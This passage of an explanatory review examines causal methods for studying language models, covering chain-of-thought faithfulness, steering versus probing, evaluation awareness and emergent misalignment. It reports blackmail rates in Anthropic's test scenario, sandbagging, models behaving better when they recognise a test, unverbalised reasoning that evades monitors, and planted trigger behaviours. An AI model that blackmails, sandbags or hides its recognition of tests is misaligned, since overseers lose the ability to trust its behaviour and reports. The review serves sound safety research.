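| Task | Altering the reasoning, before and after training | Adding a biased hint, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (maths) | 90.2% → 72.9% | 13.1% → 0% |
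| ProofWriter (logic) | 49.9% → 39.2% | 11.2% → 1.5% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 27.3% → 27.7% | 3.1% → 1.9% |

All three changed class because the hint lost influence. The reasoning's influence fell on two of them and barely changed on the third. Reinforcement learning moved the model towards the mediator structure, as Fu and colleagues define it, mainly by making the model harder to mislead. It did not make the answers depend more on the reasoning. On addition, which the training did not cover, the hint's effect rose from 7.2% to 20.4%.

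Bao and colleagues had earlier looked at two other kinds of training, using versions of Mistral 7B. Supervised fine-tuning and the preference training that followed it both weakened the average effect of reasoning on the answer. In Fu and colleagues' figures, the relative effect of the hint also fell from 39.4% to 19.7% after preference training, but addition alone accounts for 16.7 points of that 19.7-point drop. The fine-tuned model got 3% of the additions right, and the hint reduced this to zero, which counts as a relative effect of 100%. The preference-trained model got none right even without the hint, so its effect counts as zero.

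Dalton's experiments also suggest that Olmo's later training improved the reasoning it writes more than its ability to use written reasoning. Olmo's developers published the model after each of three stages: fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. Dalton gave each version the reasoning that the others had written and asked for the answer. This intervention is gentler than altering digits, because a closely related model really produced every text. Given the same reasoning, the three versions were about equally accurate, but all of them did better with reasoning from the final version. Dalton notes that each stage also used different data, so these comparisons can't show that reinforcement learning itself caused the improvement.

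### Hints planted in the reasoning

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) added text to the reasoning instead of altering existing text. They asked three open reasoning models 50 questions such as "List the five greatest scientists of the 20th century." For each question, they chose an item the models nearly always included (Einstein, in this example) and inserted an instruction to leave it out, along with a reason. The reason was either hostile (the model hates humans) or plausible (pseudoscientific groups have misused Einstein's name).

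The experiment included 15,000 answers without a planted sentence and 30,000 with one. The chosen item appeared in more than 99% of the answers without a planted sentence. With one, its frequency fell by 56 to 93 percentage points, depending on the model and the reason. DeepSeek-R1's answers changed least, and it still named the item 44% of the time when the reason was plausible.

These large effects show that models do not ignore their reasoning text altogether. But the planted sentence is an order that the models would be unlikely to write themselves, and obeying an order in the reasoning is different from deriving an answer from that reasoning. The questions also have no single correct answer, so the models had nothing to calculate that might have conflicted with the order. A sum or a logic problem would give them more reason to reject it.

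When asked why they had left the item out, the models mentioned the planted reason in 1.0% to 17.9% of cases when it was hostile and in 14.2% to 70.9% when it was plausible. So even when reasoning text determines the answer, the model's later explanation may omit that reasoning.

### When the model settles on an answer

So far the reasoning has been a single node in the graph, but different parts of a long text can play different roles. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to find the point at which a model settles on its answer. At each step, they used the model's internal state to estimate the probability it already gave to the correct answer. They counted a probability above 0.3 as commitment, then checked whether the answer had appeared in the text yet.

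Across nine open models and seven benchmarks, the two measures agreed on only 61.9% of steps. In 58.0% of the detected mismatches, the model kept writing while the internal estimate barely changed. Replacing the text of these steps changed final accuracy by 0.2 points, which is consistent with no effect. Replacing neighbouring or randomly chosen steps harmed accuracy more.

A reasoning text can therefore contain both structures:

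question → early steps → settled answer → final answer

settled answer → later steps

The early steps are a mediator. The later steps and the final answer form a fork, because both come from an answer the model has already reached. Altering only the later steps would therefore suggest that the written reasoning has no effect on the answer, while altering only the early steps would suggest that the model relies on all of it.

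The internal estimate is imperfect because a model might represent its answer in a form that the method misses. Early commitment doesn't make reasoning useless. Reasoning tended to raise accuracy more where the two measures agreed less, with a correlation of −0.42 across 35 model-benchmark pairs. One planning benchmark strongly influences that figure, so the link is tentative.

### Is the real reasoning in the hidden states?

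Wang (2026) argues in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* that researchers should study a model's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes while writing, rather than assume that its text is the reasoning. Researchers can sometimes read an answer from the hidden states before it appears in the text, and changing those states can improve a model's reasoning even when it writes no steps.

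Wang also takes seriously a third account, in which writing helps because it gives the model extra computation, not because of what the text means. On some tasks, models keep much of the benefit when meaningless filler replaces the steps. Deleting the reasoning therefore removes both its content and the extra computation, while replacing it with filler of the same length removes the content and keeps the computation.

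Wang compared methods based on each account, using the same amount of computation for each. Methods that work on hidden states did best on school maths problems, by 1.9 points. Methods that work on the text did best, by 2.3 points, on questions where the setup forced the model to follow its own written search plan. On harder maths, using more computation did best, by 3.4 points. Wang therefore defends the focus on hidden states as a default for ordinary tasks, not as a general law.

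Even where that default holds, it doesn't settle whether the text is a mediator. A model computes each word from its hidden states, then uses that word to compute later ones. The path could therefore run from hidden states to text to later hidden states to the answer, which would make the text a mediator even though all the computing took place inside the model. The graph is a chain if the information reaches the answer through the text, and a fork if it bypasses the text.

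### Do hard tasks make the text necessary?

When a task is hard, there is good reason to expect the information behind the answer to pass through the written reasoning, because a model can do only a limited number of successive operations for each word it writes. If a problem needs more than that, the model can write down an intermediate result and use it when computing later words. An easy sum doesn't need this, so the written steps may not contribute to the answer.

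Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested this mainly on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model. They took problems that it had answered correctly in several steps, put an error into one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. The table shows how often the model followed the error to a wrong answer, along with its ordinary accuracy as a measure of difficulty:

| Benchmark | Ordinary accuracy | Followed the error |
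|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

This comparison doesn't separate the effect of task difficulty from that of the kind of error, because the errors in GSM8K were wrong numbers or operations and the errors elsewhere were false statements. Jia and Mu so also tested the missing combinations of task and error. False statements in GSM8K led to a wrong answer only 6.5% of the time, while wrong numbers in the multistep arithmetic problems of BIG-Bench Hard did so 64.5% of the time. Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the variation that their statistical model explains to the task and 0.8% to the kind of error.

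The kind of error can also matter within a task. On the same arithmetic problems, false statements misled the model at most 24.2% of the time, far less often than wrong numbers did. A model may rely on the figures in its reasoning and make little use of the claims around them.

Jia and Mu conclude that on easy tasks the text gives no information to someone monitoring the model. But text that doesn't produce the answer can still be a proxy for it if both come from the same internal answer. A monitor could then learn something from the text, though less reliably than if the text produced the answer. On addition problems, for example, GPT-4 wrote many wrong steps but still reached right totals.

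Written reasoning doesn't always matter more on harder problems. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, gave two small Qwen3 models invented facts and asked questions that took two to six successive lookups. They replaced one intermediate result in the model's reasoning with another and counted a success only if the model gave the specific answer that followed from the replacement. This test is stricter than measuring a drop in accuracy, which any disturbance might cause.

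Editing a result in the written steps led the larger Qwen model, with 4 billion parameters, to give the predicted answer 88.2% of the time. Replacing the model's internal activations for that result, instead of the text, lowered the figure to 76.9%. By this second measure, the larger model depended on its written steps about equally at every problem length, with figures between 75% and 79%. For the smaller Qwen model, with 1.7 billion parameters, the figure fell from 68.4% with two lookups to 29.7% with six, and the text-editing figure fell too. On harder problems, the written steps mattered more for Gemma, about the same for the larger Qwen model and less for the smaller one.

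Part of the disagreement may come from different definitions of "hard". Jia and Mu measure difficulty by the model's own accuracy, so their hard tasks are the ones the model does badly on, whereas the number of lookups is a property of the problem. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) mapped the influence of individual parts of a reasoning text and found notable differences between models and subject areas, which also fits these results. Whether written reasoning produces the answer therefore has to be tested for each model and task, and sometimes for each part of the text.

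## Do internal states drive the behaviour or only track it?

If a model's answer is fixed before it finishes writing its reasoning, its hidden states (activations) must already encode that answer. Researchers can read and change these states. But a state that predicts a behaviour may be only a proxy for it, just as an answer's length can predict a high score without causing it.

In the refusal example of Joshi and colleagues, the activations at one layer (a stage of the network's computation) predict refusal, but a concept encoded in earlier layers, such as danger, may drive both:

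activations at this layer ← earlier concept → refusal

A more accurate probe can't rule out this fork, because a common cause can make the prediction perfect. Three other methods intervene on the activations, and each supports a different conclusion:

| Method | What the researcher does | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Trains a simple classifier on the activations | This layer carries information about refusal | Whether the layer contributes to refusal |
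| Ablation | Removes a component or a direction | Refusal depends on it for these prompts | Whether the removal did wider damage |
| Activation patching | Copies activations from a run on one prompt into a run on another | The difference between the prompts affects refusal through this place | Which part of the copied information mattered |
| Steering | Adds a direction to the activations | A push this way changes refusal | Whether the model normally uses this direction |

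Even a successful intervention supports a claim only about the conditions tested. Joshi and colleagues point out that it doesn't show that the same change would stop new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals), or that the altered component is *the* refusal mechanism, since other components might explain the behaviour equally well. A failed ablation is also weak evidence, because the model may hold a spare copy of the information elsewhere, as Olmo did with its carried digits.

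A direction that detects a concept in a model's activations can suppress that concept when added to them. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, took the difference between a model's average activations on texts with a concept and texts without it. Adding that difference should promote the concept, but in some attention heads, components that move information between words, in all three models, the direction separated the texts very well and suppressed the concept when added. The researchers then used the effect on later heads to work out which directions to reverse, without generating any text, and this improved steering in 27 of 30 experiments. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relationship between how far apart a direction's positive and negative examples lay and how well it steered.

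### How much of an effect passes through a state

Suppose a request is on the borderline of what a model will answer, and a user words it either neutrally (X = 0) or alarmingly (X = 1). M = 1 means that the model's activations register danger, and Y = 1 that it refuses. The wording may affect refusal through M or by some other route. Write Y(x, M(x′)) for the outcome when the wording is x but the state is the one that wording x′ would have produced. Then:

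- Total effect = E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]
- Natural direct effect = E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]
- Natural indirect effect = E[Y(0, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]

The direct effect changes the wording but keeps the state that neutral wording would have produced. The indirect effect keeps the neutral wording but changes the state. Suppose alarming wording produces the danger state 80% of the time and neutral wording 20% of the time, that nothing else drives both the state and refusal, and that the model refuses at these invented rates:

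| | Danger state | No danger state |
|---|---|---|
| Alarming wording | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Neutral wording | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The four averages are:

- Alarming wording with its own state: 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.72
- Neutral wording with its own state: 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.36
- Alarming wording with the state from neutral wording: 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.48
- Neutral wording with the state from alarming wording: 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.54

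The total effect is 0.36, the direct effect is 0.12 and the indirect effect is 0.18. The direct and indirect effects add up to only 0.30 because the wording and the state interact. The danger state raises refusal by 40 percentage points when the wording is alarming and by 30 when it is neutral.

Now suppose the state only tracks the wording. The model refuses 72% of alarming requests and 36% of neutral ones, whatever its state. The total effect is still 0.36, but the indirect effect is zero. A probe would still look useful, because if half the requests are alarming, the model refuses 65% of the time when the danger state is present and 43% when it is absent.

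Activation patching can measure the indirect effect directly. The experimenter runs the model on the alarming request, saves the activations, and copies them into a run on the neutral request. Medical researchers can't do the equivalent, because no patient can go without a drug and still have the blood pressure the drug would have produced. The copied activations may represent more than danger, though, so the experiment measures the combined effect of everything copied.

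### Two explanations for Claude's blackmail rates

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (Baek, Li and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the term implies nothing about consciousness. Evaluation awareness matters because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will look safer than it is.

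In one version of its 2025 blackmail scenario, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment before going on. The model called the situation real in 107 of 500 samples (21.4%) and an evaluation in 324 (64.8%), and didn't commit itself in the rest. It blackmailed the executive in about 59 (55.1%) of the samples where it had called the situation real, compared with about 21 (6.5%) of those where it had called it an evaluation.

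Either of these graphs could produce the gap:

- Mediator: early reasoning → judgement that the situation is real → blackmail
- Fork: statement that the situation is real ← early reasoning → blackmail

In the fork, the model might dwell on the urgency of the threat, which makes it more likely both to call the situation real and to resort to blackmail. Or it might already lean towards blackmail and call the situation real because that fits this inclination.

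The samples apparently shared one prompt, so the model started from essentially the same activations each time, and its runs diverged through the random choice of words. Any common cause of the verdict and the blackmail must therefore lie in what the model wrote before its verdict. An experimenter could stop the model just before the verdict, insert each possible verdict in turn and let it continue. If the blackmail rate barely changed, a common cause would be the better explanation. Anthropic didn't report such a test, and warned that it could not be sure of its conclusions because a model's stated reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision.

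The notice may also have created much of the awareness it was meant to reveal. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that most open models voiced almost no awareness in such scenarios, and that removing instructions to reflect on their own thinking stopped even capable models from voicing any.

### Changing what the model writes about the test

The kind of test a model suspects also matters. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, studied Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model, on 55 harmful requests that often made it write about being tested. Sometimes it suspected a test of its capabilities, such as following instructions, and sometimes a test of its safety, such as whether it would refuse. Without steering, it complied 32 percentage points more often when it suspected a capabilities test than when it suspected a safety test. When the researchers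 steered it, the gap ranged from 24 to 46 points.

This gap is also only a correlation, since earlier reasoning could lead to both the suspicion and the refusal. The researchers therefore took reasoning that didn't mention a test, replaced one sentence with a suspicion, and sampled 50 continuations for each of 52 requests. The sentence always began "Wait, the user might be testing". These are six of the 12 endings they tried:

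| Ending | Refused |
|---|---|
| "my ability to follow complex instructions" | 48.8% |
| "me for capabilities" | 55.9% |
| "me" (the reference) | 58.7% |
| "if I can generate such content" | 61.6% |
| "me for safety" | 61.7% |
| "my ability to refuse" | 70.7% |

Apart from the reference, the researchers tested five capability endings and six safety endings. Ten of these 11 shifted refusal in the predicted direction, and seven of those shifts were statistically significant. The exception was "if I can generate such content", which the researchers had classed as a capability ending but which raised refusal. A second model, OLMo-3-32B-Think, showed the same overall pattern and the same exception.

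So what the model writes about the test affects its behaviour, but the size of the effect is less clear. The largest contrast, 21.9 points, involves an ending that mentions refusing, which may partly act as a suggestion to refuse. The endings "for capabilities" and "for safety" differ by one word and produce a 5.8-point gap. Much of the 32-point gap in natural reasoning may therefore come from an earlier cause shared by what the model writes and how it behaves. However, an inserted sentence may also influence behaviour less than a suspicion the model reached by itself.

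Zhuang and Aranguri tried to remove a model's suspicion by cutting off its reasoning just before the sentence that voiced it and letting the model continue. In 66% of continuations, the model voiced the same kind of suspicion again, usually within a few sentences. The disposition evidently came from the prompt and the earlier text, so deleting the sentence didn't remove it. Analysing only the continuations without the suspicion wouldn't solve the problem either, because those runs may have differed in other ways from the start.

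### Changing the activations

A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, in which case editing its text can't isolate that recognition. Hua et al. (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, trained a model to write type hints (optional labels in Python code) in evaluation settings. They then suppressed the habit by steering with a direction they had taken from the model before this training. This is good evidence that steering can work when recognition drives a behaviour. But they had trained that link into the model, so the result doesn't show that recognition drives blackmail or refusal elsewhere.

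Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used the same kind of direction in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* to compare three things that people often treat as one. They built the direction from 16 pairs of prompts, each with one prompt from a "real user" and one from an "AI evaluator".

- **Representation.** In all six open models, the direction distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random test prompt as more test-like than a random ordinary one, so guessing gives 0.5.
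- **Verbalization.** A second model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how clearly it showed awareness of a test. At least 93.9% of every model's answers scored 0. The correlation with the probe's reading of the same prompt stayed below 0.19, and in four of the six models it was weaker than a random direction could achieve.
- **Control.** Pushing the activations towards "evaluation" raised the average verbalization score by about 0.2, 0.7 and 1.5 points in three models. A fourth responded irregularly and sometimes returned empty answers.

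The correlation may be weak partly because the models rarely mentioned tests, which left little variation for the probe to predict. Steering also tests something different from the correlation. At the highest strengths, Heidari and colleagues added a vector as long as the average activation. The result shows the effect of a push that large, which may be quite unlike the effect of the smaller natural differences between prompts.

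Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, found a sharper split between a direction's effect on behaviour and its ability to predict it. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its answer when it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, steering along an "evaluation" direction raised use of the sign from 5.0% to 40.8%, and steering the opposite way cut it to 0.2%. On ordinary user conversations, the same interventions raised the rate from 14.8% to 37.5% and cut it to 0.9%. Yet when the direction was used as a probe on those conversations, it predicted the sign no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.48.

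A likely reason is that the direction came from prompts that state who is talking to the model, whereas the trained model mostly inferred from the form of the question that it was being tested. The direction may capture recognition that comes from being told and miss recognition that comes from inference. Ten probes and two other kinds of readout did little better, and the best had a median AUROC of 0.72 across four datasets.

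Evidence on safety-relevant behaviour is mixed. Baek and colleagues report that when Anthropic suppressed activations related to awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, misbehaviour increased. Donnelly and colleagues cite an experiment by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff in which adding or removing stated awareness had at most small effects on open reasoning models. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports steering experiments in which the effect of test awareness on safety differed between models, so a result for one model may not predict even the direction of the effect in another.

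### An effect does not name its cause

If steering with a "scheming" direction makes a model more sensitive to signs of a test, one possible explanation is that scheming drives evaluation awareness. Baek and colleagues tested a rival explanation, that models which act differently under observation are trying to please researchers.

One experiment steered GPT-OSS-20B with two sets of features. The sycophancy features were active on prompts about pleasing evaluators or earning good ratings, and the scheming features were active on prompts about getting caught or protecting one's goals. The experimenters told the model to write type hints if it suspected an evaluation, and measured how well it distinguished text written by researchers from text written by ordinary users. Steering with the sycophancy features improved this about as much as steering with the scheming features.

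The result undermines the claim that scheming in particular drives the awareness, but it doesn't establish sycophancy as the cause. The scheming and sycophancy features may overlap, or many other interventions of that strength might have the same effect. The experiment also measured recognition of a test, not the misbehaviour that the two explanations are about. Baek and colleagues say their results don't rule out scheming.

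A convincing steering test therefore needs at least four controls:

- **Random directions of equal size**, to show that the effect doesn't come from disturbing the model in general. Zhuang and Aranguri cite a replication in which unrelated vectors suppressed evaluation awareness as well as dedicated ones.
- **A dose-response curve**, to show that stronger pushes have larger effects and that pushes the other way reverse them, over a range where the model still writes sensibly.
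- **Both addition and removal.** Addition shows that the direction can produce the behaviour, and removal shows whether the behaviour depends on it.
- **Unrelated behaviours**, to show that the push hasn't simply made the model worse at everything.

The LessWrong post *eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage* used all four. It tested whether a direction for evaluation awareness in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct drives sandbagging (deliberately answering below one's ability). The direction identified new descriptions of a test with an AUROC of about 0.81. But across nine steering strengths, accuracy changed by only 1.8 points, which was no more than steering with 24 random directions could explain. Removing the direction moved accuracy slightly towards its honest level, and unrelated abilities didn't change.

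Steering at a later layer changed accuracy by 11.3 points, but the change went the wrong way, and steering along random directions, as a control, changed it just as much. The probe at that layer had an AUROC of 0.99 on the kind of descriptions used to build it but only 0.64 on new ones, about what prompt length, formatting or random directions could achieve. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) likewise compared its probes with classifiers that used only prompt length or special tokens.

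The sandbagging result is preliminary because it comes from one small model prompted to sandbag, and because the pushes were gentle.

### What counts as equal size

Experimenters usually give random directions the same length as the real one. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, explain why equal length is not an equal dose. They measure the dose, κ, by how far steering shifts the model's word probabilities on neutral prompts. For small pushes:

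κ ≈ ½ c² vᵀFv

Here c is the length of the push, v its direction, and F a matrix that describes how sensitive the word probabilities are to pushes in each direction. If vᵀFv is four times as large for one direction as for another, a push of the same length gives four times the dose, so a fair comparison requires halving the length in the more sensitive direction. Luo and colleagues matched their directions at a dose of about 0.1. The sandbagging experiment's strongest pushes had a dose of about 0.001 by a similar measure, so its flat curve is weak evidence about the effects of stronger steering.

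They then tested a direction meant to reduce sycophancy in Qwen3-14B. Adding it shifted the model's preference for the intended answer by 4.2 on their scale, and reversing it gave −3.9. None of 320 plain random directions did as well, but this is an easy comparison to pass, because in a space with thousands of dimensions almost every random direction is nearly perpendicular to the one being tested.

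For a stricter comparison, Luo and colleagues rebuilt the direction from the same pairs of examples after randomly swapping the positive and negative labels within pairs. Four of these 320 directions outperformed the real one, so it failed their preset 1% threshold. But swapping labels often leaves much of the original direction in place, and all four pointed largely the same way as the real direction, with cosine similarities of 0.80 to 0.93, where 1 means identical. The failure therefore doesn't show that the effect was unspecific. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting how similar the random directions are to the real one, so that readers can judge what the comparison could detect.

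The average also doesn't show that steering moved the answer the wrong way by 1.5 or more on at least seven of the 128 test questions.

### When prediction is enough

Some researchers think this demand for causal evidence is too strict. Joshi and colleagues describe a shift towards "pragmatic interpretability", in which researchers judge methods by measurable success on useful tasks rather than by whether they explain the model. On this view, a monitor only needs to predict behaviour. If a probe flags the runs in which an agent is likely to sabotage its work, and people then read those runs, the probe doesn't have to detect what causes the sabotage.

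That defence is fair if users only read the monitor's output, on cases like those they validated it on. Joshi and colleagues reply that causal analysis is still needed to tell when that success will carry over to new conditions. In a fork, the state predicts the behaviour only as long as the common cause keeps driving both.

Predictions also have to be tested against the right outcome. Donnelly and colleagues cite the UK AI Security Institute's comparison of two Claude models. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the rate at which the model spontaneously mentioned being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. But when the testers asked after each interaction, the rate at which it identified the test rose from 12.5% to 45.5%. Monitoring only the spontaneous mentions would have suggested that awareness of being tested was falling.

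Anyone who plans to act on an internal state needs causal evidence about it. Evaluators may suppress an "evaluation" direction and assume that the model then behaves as it would in deployment. If the direction only tracks the model's recognition of the test, the model can still recognise the test and behave well because of it, and the evaluators will be wrongly reassured. Developers who train a model until a probe stops firing run a similar risk, since training may change the state the probe measures without changing the behaviour.

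A direction can also control a behaviour without being a good way to monitor it. The direction that strongly affected the use of the section sign in Donnelly and colleagues' study would have been useless for predicting it in ordinary conversations. A developer who wants to both monitor and suppress a behaviour has to test each use separately, and may need a different direction for each.

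## Which part of training produced the behaviour?

If steering shows that an internal state drives a behaviour, we still don't know what in training put that state there. The most direct way to find out is leave-out retraining, in which an experimenter removes the suspected data, trains the model again from the same starting point and checks whether the behaviour still appears. This intervenes on the first node of the graph:

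training data → weights → behaviour

Removing data also shortens training, which could weaken a behaviour by itself. The experimenter therefore trains another model with an equally large random set of examples removed instead. Both comparisons need to be repeated with several random seeds. To test whether a reward produced the behaviour, the experimenter retrains without that reward. OpenAI's account of the goblins does not include this experiment.

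If the behaviour weakens only when the suspected data are missing, those data contributed to it. If the behaviour persists without them, they may still have contributed, because other parts of training may also be enough to produce it.

Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, ran this test on a planted behaviour with a known cause. The paper introduces BehaviorTrace, an open toolkit for checking methods that trace behaviour to training data. A small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, learned to respond to the nonsense word "frobnitz" with another, "QZXBT". Ten worked examples introduced the association, and reinforcement learning then strengthened it by giving a bonus to some rollouts (attempts at a prompt) that contained "QZXBT".

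Retraining without the rollouts that had earned the bonus cut the share of test prompts that produced "QZXBT" by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points on three seeds. Removing an equal number of randomly chosen other rollouts did not change the share on any seed. There were only 20 test prompts, so the 15-point drop represents three prompts, but the difference from random removal held on every seed. On the first seed, the model still produced the word about 65% of the time after the bonus rollouts were removed, because the ten worked examples had already taught it. The bonus rollouts therefore explain only the rise from 65% to 100%.

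### Estimating influence from gradients

Retraining a large model once for every suspect is expensive. Methods of training-data attribution try to estimate the result from gradients instead. Let g_z be the gradient of the loss on a training example z, and g_b the gradient of the loss on an example of the behaviour. A training step of size α on z moves the weights by −α g_z, so the loss on the behaviour changes by approximately:

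−α (g_z · g_b)

If the dot product is large and positive, training on z makes the behaviour more likely. TracIn adds up these products over saved copies of the model. TRAK compresses the gradients first and corrects for correlations among them. GAS divides by the lengths of the gradients, because examples with large gradients would otherwise dominate the ranking.

The dot product equals |g_z| × |g_b| × cos θ, where θ is the angle between the gradients. Only the angle depends on whether the example pushes towards this behaviour. Ranking by |g_z| alone is a useful control because it doesn't use the behaviour.

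Nautiyal tried this control in a closely related setup, where the bonus applied only during the first 200 of 1,000 training steps. The scores show what share of the top-ranked rollouts had earned the bonus, with the length of the list equal to the true number of such rollouts:

| Method | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAS | 0.404 | 0.383 | 0.421 |
| TracIn | 0.402 | 0.392 | 0.413 |
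| TRAK-style | 0.399 | 0.384 | 0.415 |
| Gradient size alone | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |

Gradient size alone beat every targeted method on two of the three seeds. Without that control, a score four times better than chance would look like successful attribution.

The reason lies in the training algorithm, GRPO. For each prompt, the model wrote a group of four answers. The algorithm subtracted the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divided by the standard deviation. If all four rewards are 1, no answer stands out and the group adds nothing to the gradient. If a bonus of 8 raises one of them to 9, the scaled rewards become about 1.7 for that answer and −0.6 for each of the others, and the group does change the weights. The bonus therefore affected both the gradient and the behaviour:

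gradient size ← bonus → behaviour

Gradient size was a proxy for the planted cause, and anything else that made rewards uneven would also have raised gradient size. The targeted methods mostly detected the same difference between steps that changed the weights and steps that didn't. Among the early steps that did change the weights, every method, including random guessing, scored within about 0.03 of chance. This was unavoidable because all the rollouts in a step shared one gradient.

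Nautiyal then took new answers from saved copies of the model and computed a separate gradient for each one. By that stage, 82% to 93% of the answers contained "QZXBT", so the model was unlikely to write an answer without it. Fluency, measured by the average log-probability the model gave to its own words, predicted which answers contained "QZXBT" at least as well as any gradient method.

Adjusted for fluency, the gradient's direction had AUROCs of 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63 on the three seeds, and its size had AUROCs of 0.73, 0.52 and 0.74. On a fresh batch of answers from the second model, the AUROC for direction fell from 0.62 to 0.53, which is indistinguishable from chance. A single run could therefore have supported either conclusion.

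On all three seeds, however, the gradient from the "QZXBT" tokens alone pointed the same way as a target built from real answers containing the word. Attribution to particular words may therefore work better than attribution to whole answers, where many other tokens obscure the few relevant ones. But a text search would also have found the word, so the experiment can't show how well these methods would trace a behaviour with no fixed wording, such as flattery.

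### When a narrow fault spreads

Leave-out retraining can identify which data produced a behaviour without explaining why. The reason is especially puzzling in emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow fault leads to misconduct in other areas. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The models then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in answers unrelated to programming. When the training prompts requested the same code for a security course, the wider misconduct largely disappeared.

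One explanation is that the model treats the training data as evidence about who is speaking. Someone who slips insecure code to an unsuspecting user is probably malicious, and a malicious speaker would misbehave elsewhere too. This gives a fork:

insecure code ← inferred trait of the speaker → wider misconduct

A rival explanation, which requires no inferred trait, is that training changes weights to produce the fault, and some of those weights also happen to govern unrelated behaviour. Nadaf (2026) calls this the accumulation account and the trait-based explanation the inference account, and tests both on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*.

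Nadaf first looked for the trait in the model before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the model the same response twice, after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and after one describing the speaker as careful. Since only the prompt changed, the difference in activations reflected the description of the speaker. Nadaf repeated this in four domains, including medicine and code, and the resulting sets of directions in activation space overlapped far more than random ones would. Together, such directions span a persona subspace.

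If the columns of a matrix U are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace, the following operation removes it from an activation h:

h′ = h − UUᵀh

Nadaf applied this throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. In a separate test, Nadaf added the subspace to the original model, which had no harmful fine-tuning. The table shows the resulting rates of broad misalignment:

| Intervention | Persona subspace | Random control |
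|---|---|---|
| Removed throughout fine-tuning (27.7% without removal) | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Added to the original model, at the highest dose within the planned range | 45.4% | No misalignment |

The rate rose with the dose, from 0.0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%, and at least 98% of answers remained coherent. Removing the subspace only after fine-tuning cut misalignment by 36%. The subspace therefore seems to matter more for learning the misconduct than for expressing it later, although the later removal may have been a weaker intervention.

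The removal during training also stopped the model from learning the intended fault. Its score for following the trained bad advice, where 1 means full adherence, fell from 0.902 to 0. The fork predicts this, since removing a common cause should end both effects. But the result would also fit if the narrow fault caused the wider misconduct, because preventing the fault would then prevent the misconduct. The injection result supports the fork, because the original model misbehaved without ever learning the fault.

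The removal may also have left the model unable to portray any bad character. Nadaf didn't test this, and the disappearance of the fault is weak evidence about it because the same alignment scores measured both the fault and the wider misconduct. The random subspace had as many dimensions as the real one but may have carried much less of the model's activity. The experiment also used a single model that had already gone through instruction training, so it can't show whether the subspace came from pre-training, the initial training on a large body of text.

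One of Nadaf's other results fits the inference account poorly. The first training step on insecure code pushed the model towards misconduct about 7% harder than a step on the same code with an educational framing. But after 375 steps, models trained without that framing gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for models trained with it. The contrast that first suggested an inferred trait was therefore absent or even reversed in this model's behaviour.

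### Distance from the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that misconduct spreads to prompts that the model represents as similar to its training data, and they reject the idea of a general evil persona. For 12 combinations of model and dataset, they recorded activations before the harmful fine-tuning and measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the centre of the training prompts. After fine-tuning, nearer prompts produced more harmful answers. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the original models. They averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at similar distances, which hides some of the variation between individual prompts.

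A prompt's distance from the training data might be a proxy for how open-ended the prompt is. A request for advice leaves more room for a harmful answer than a request for a translation, and in the three advice datasets the open-ended prompts were closer to the training data. The insecure code data showed no strong link between open-endedness and distance, yet distance still predicted harmfulness.

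An intervention on the format of the data gives stronger support. Li and colleagues wrote the same harmful content as either advice or code, and the code produced 52.5% less misalignment on average. The accumulation account could explain this easily. The inference account needs an extra assumption, perhaps that bad advice is stronger evidence of a speaker's character than the same content written as code.

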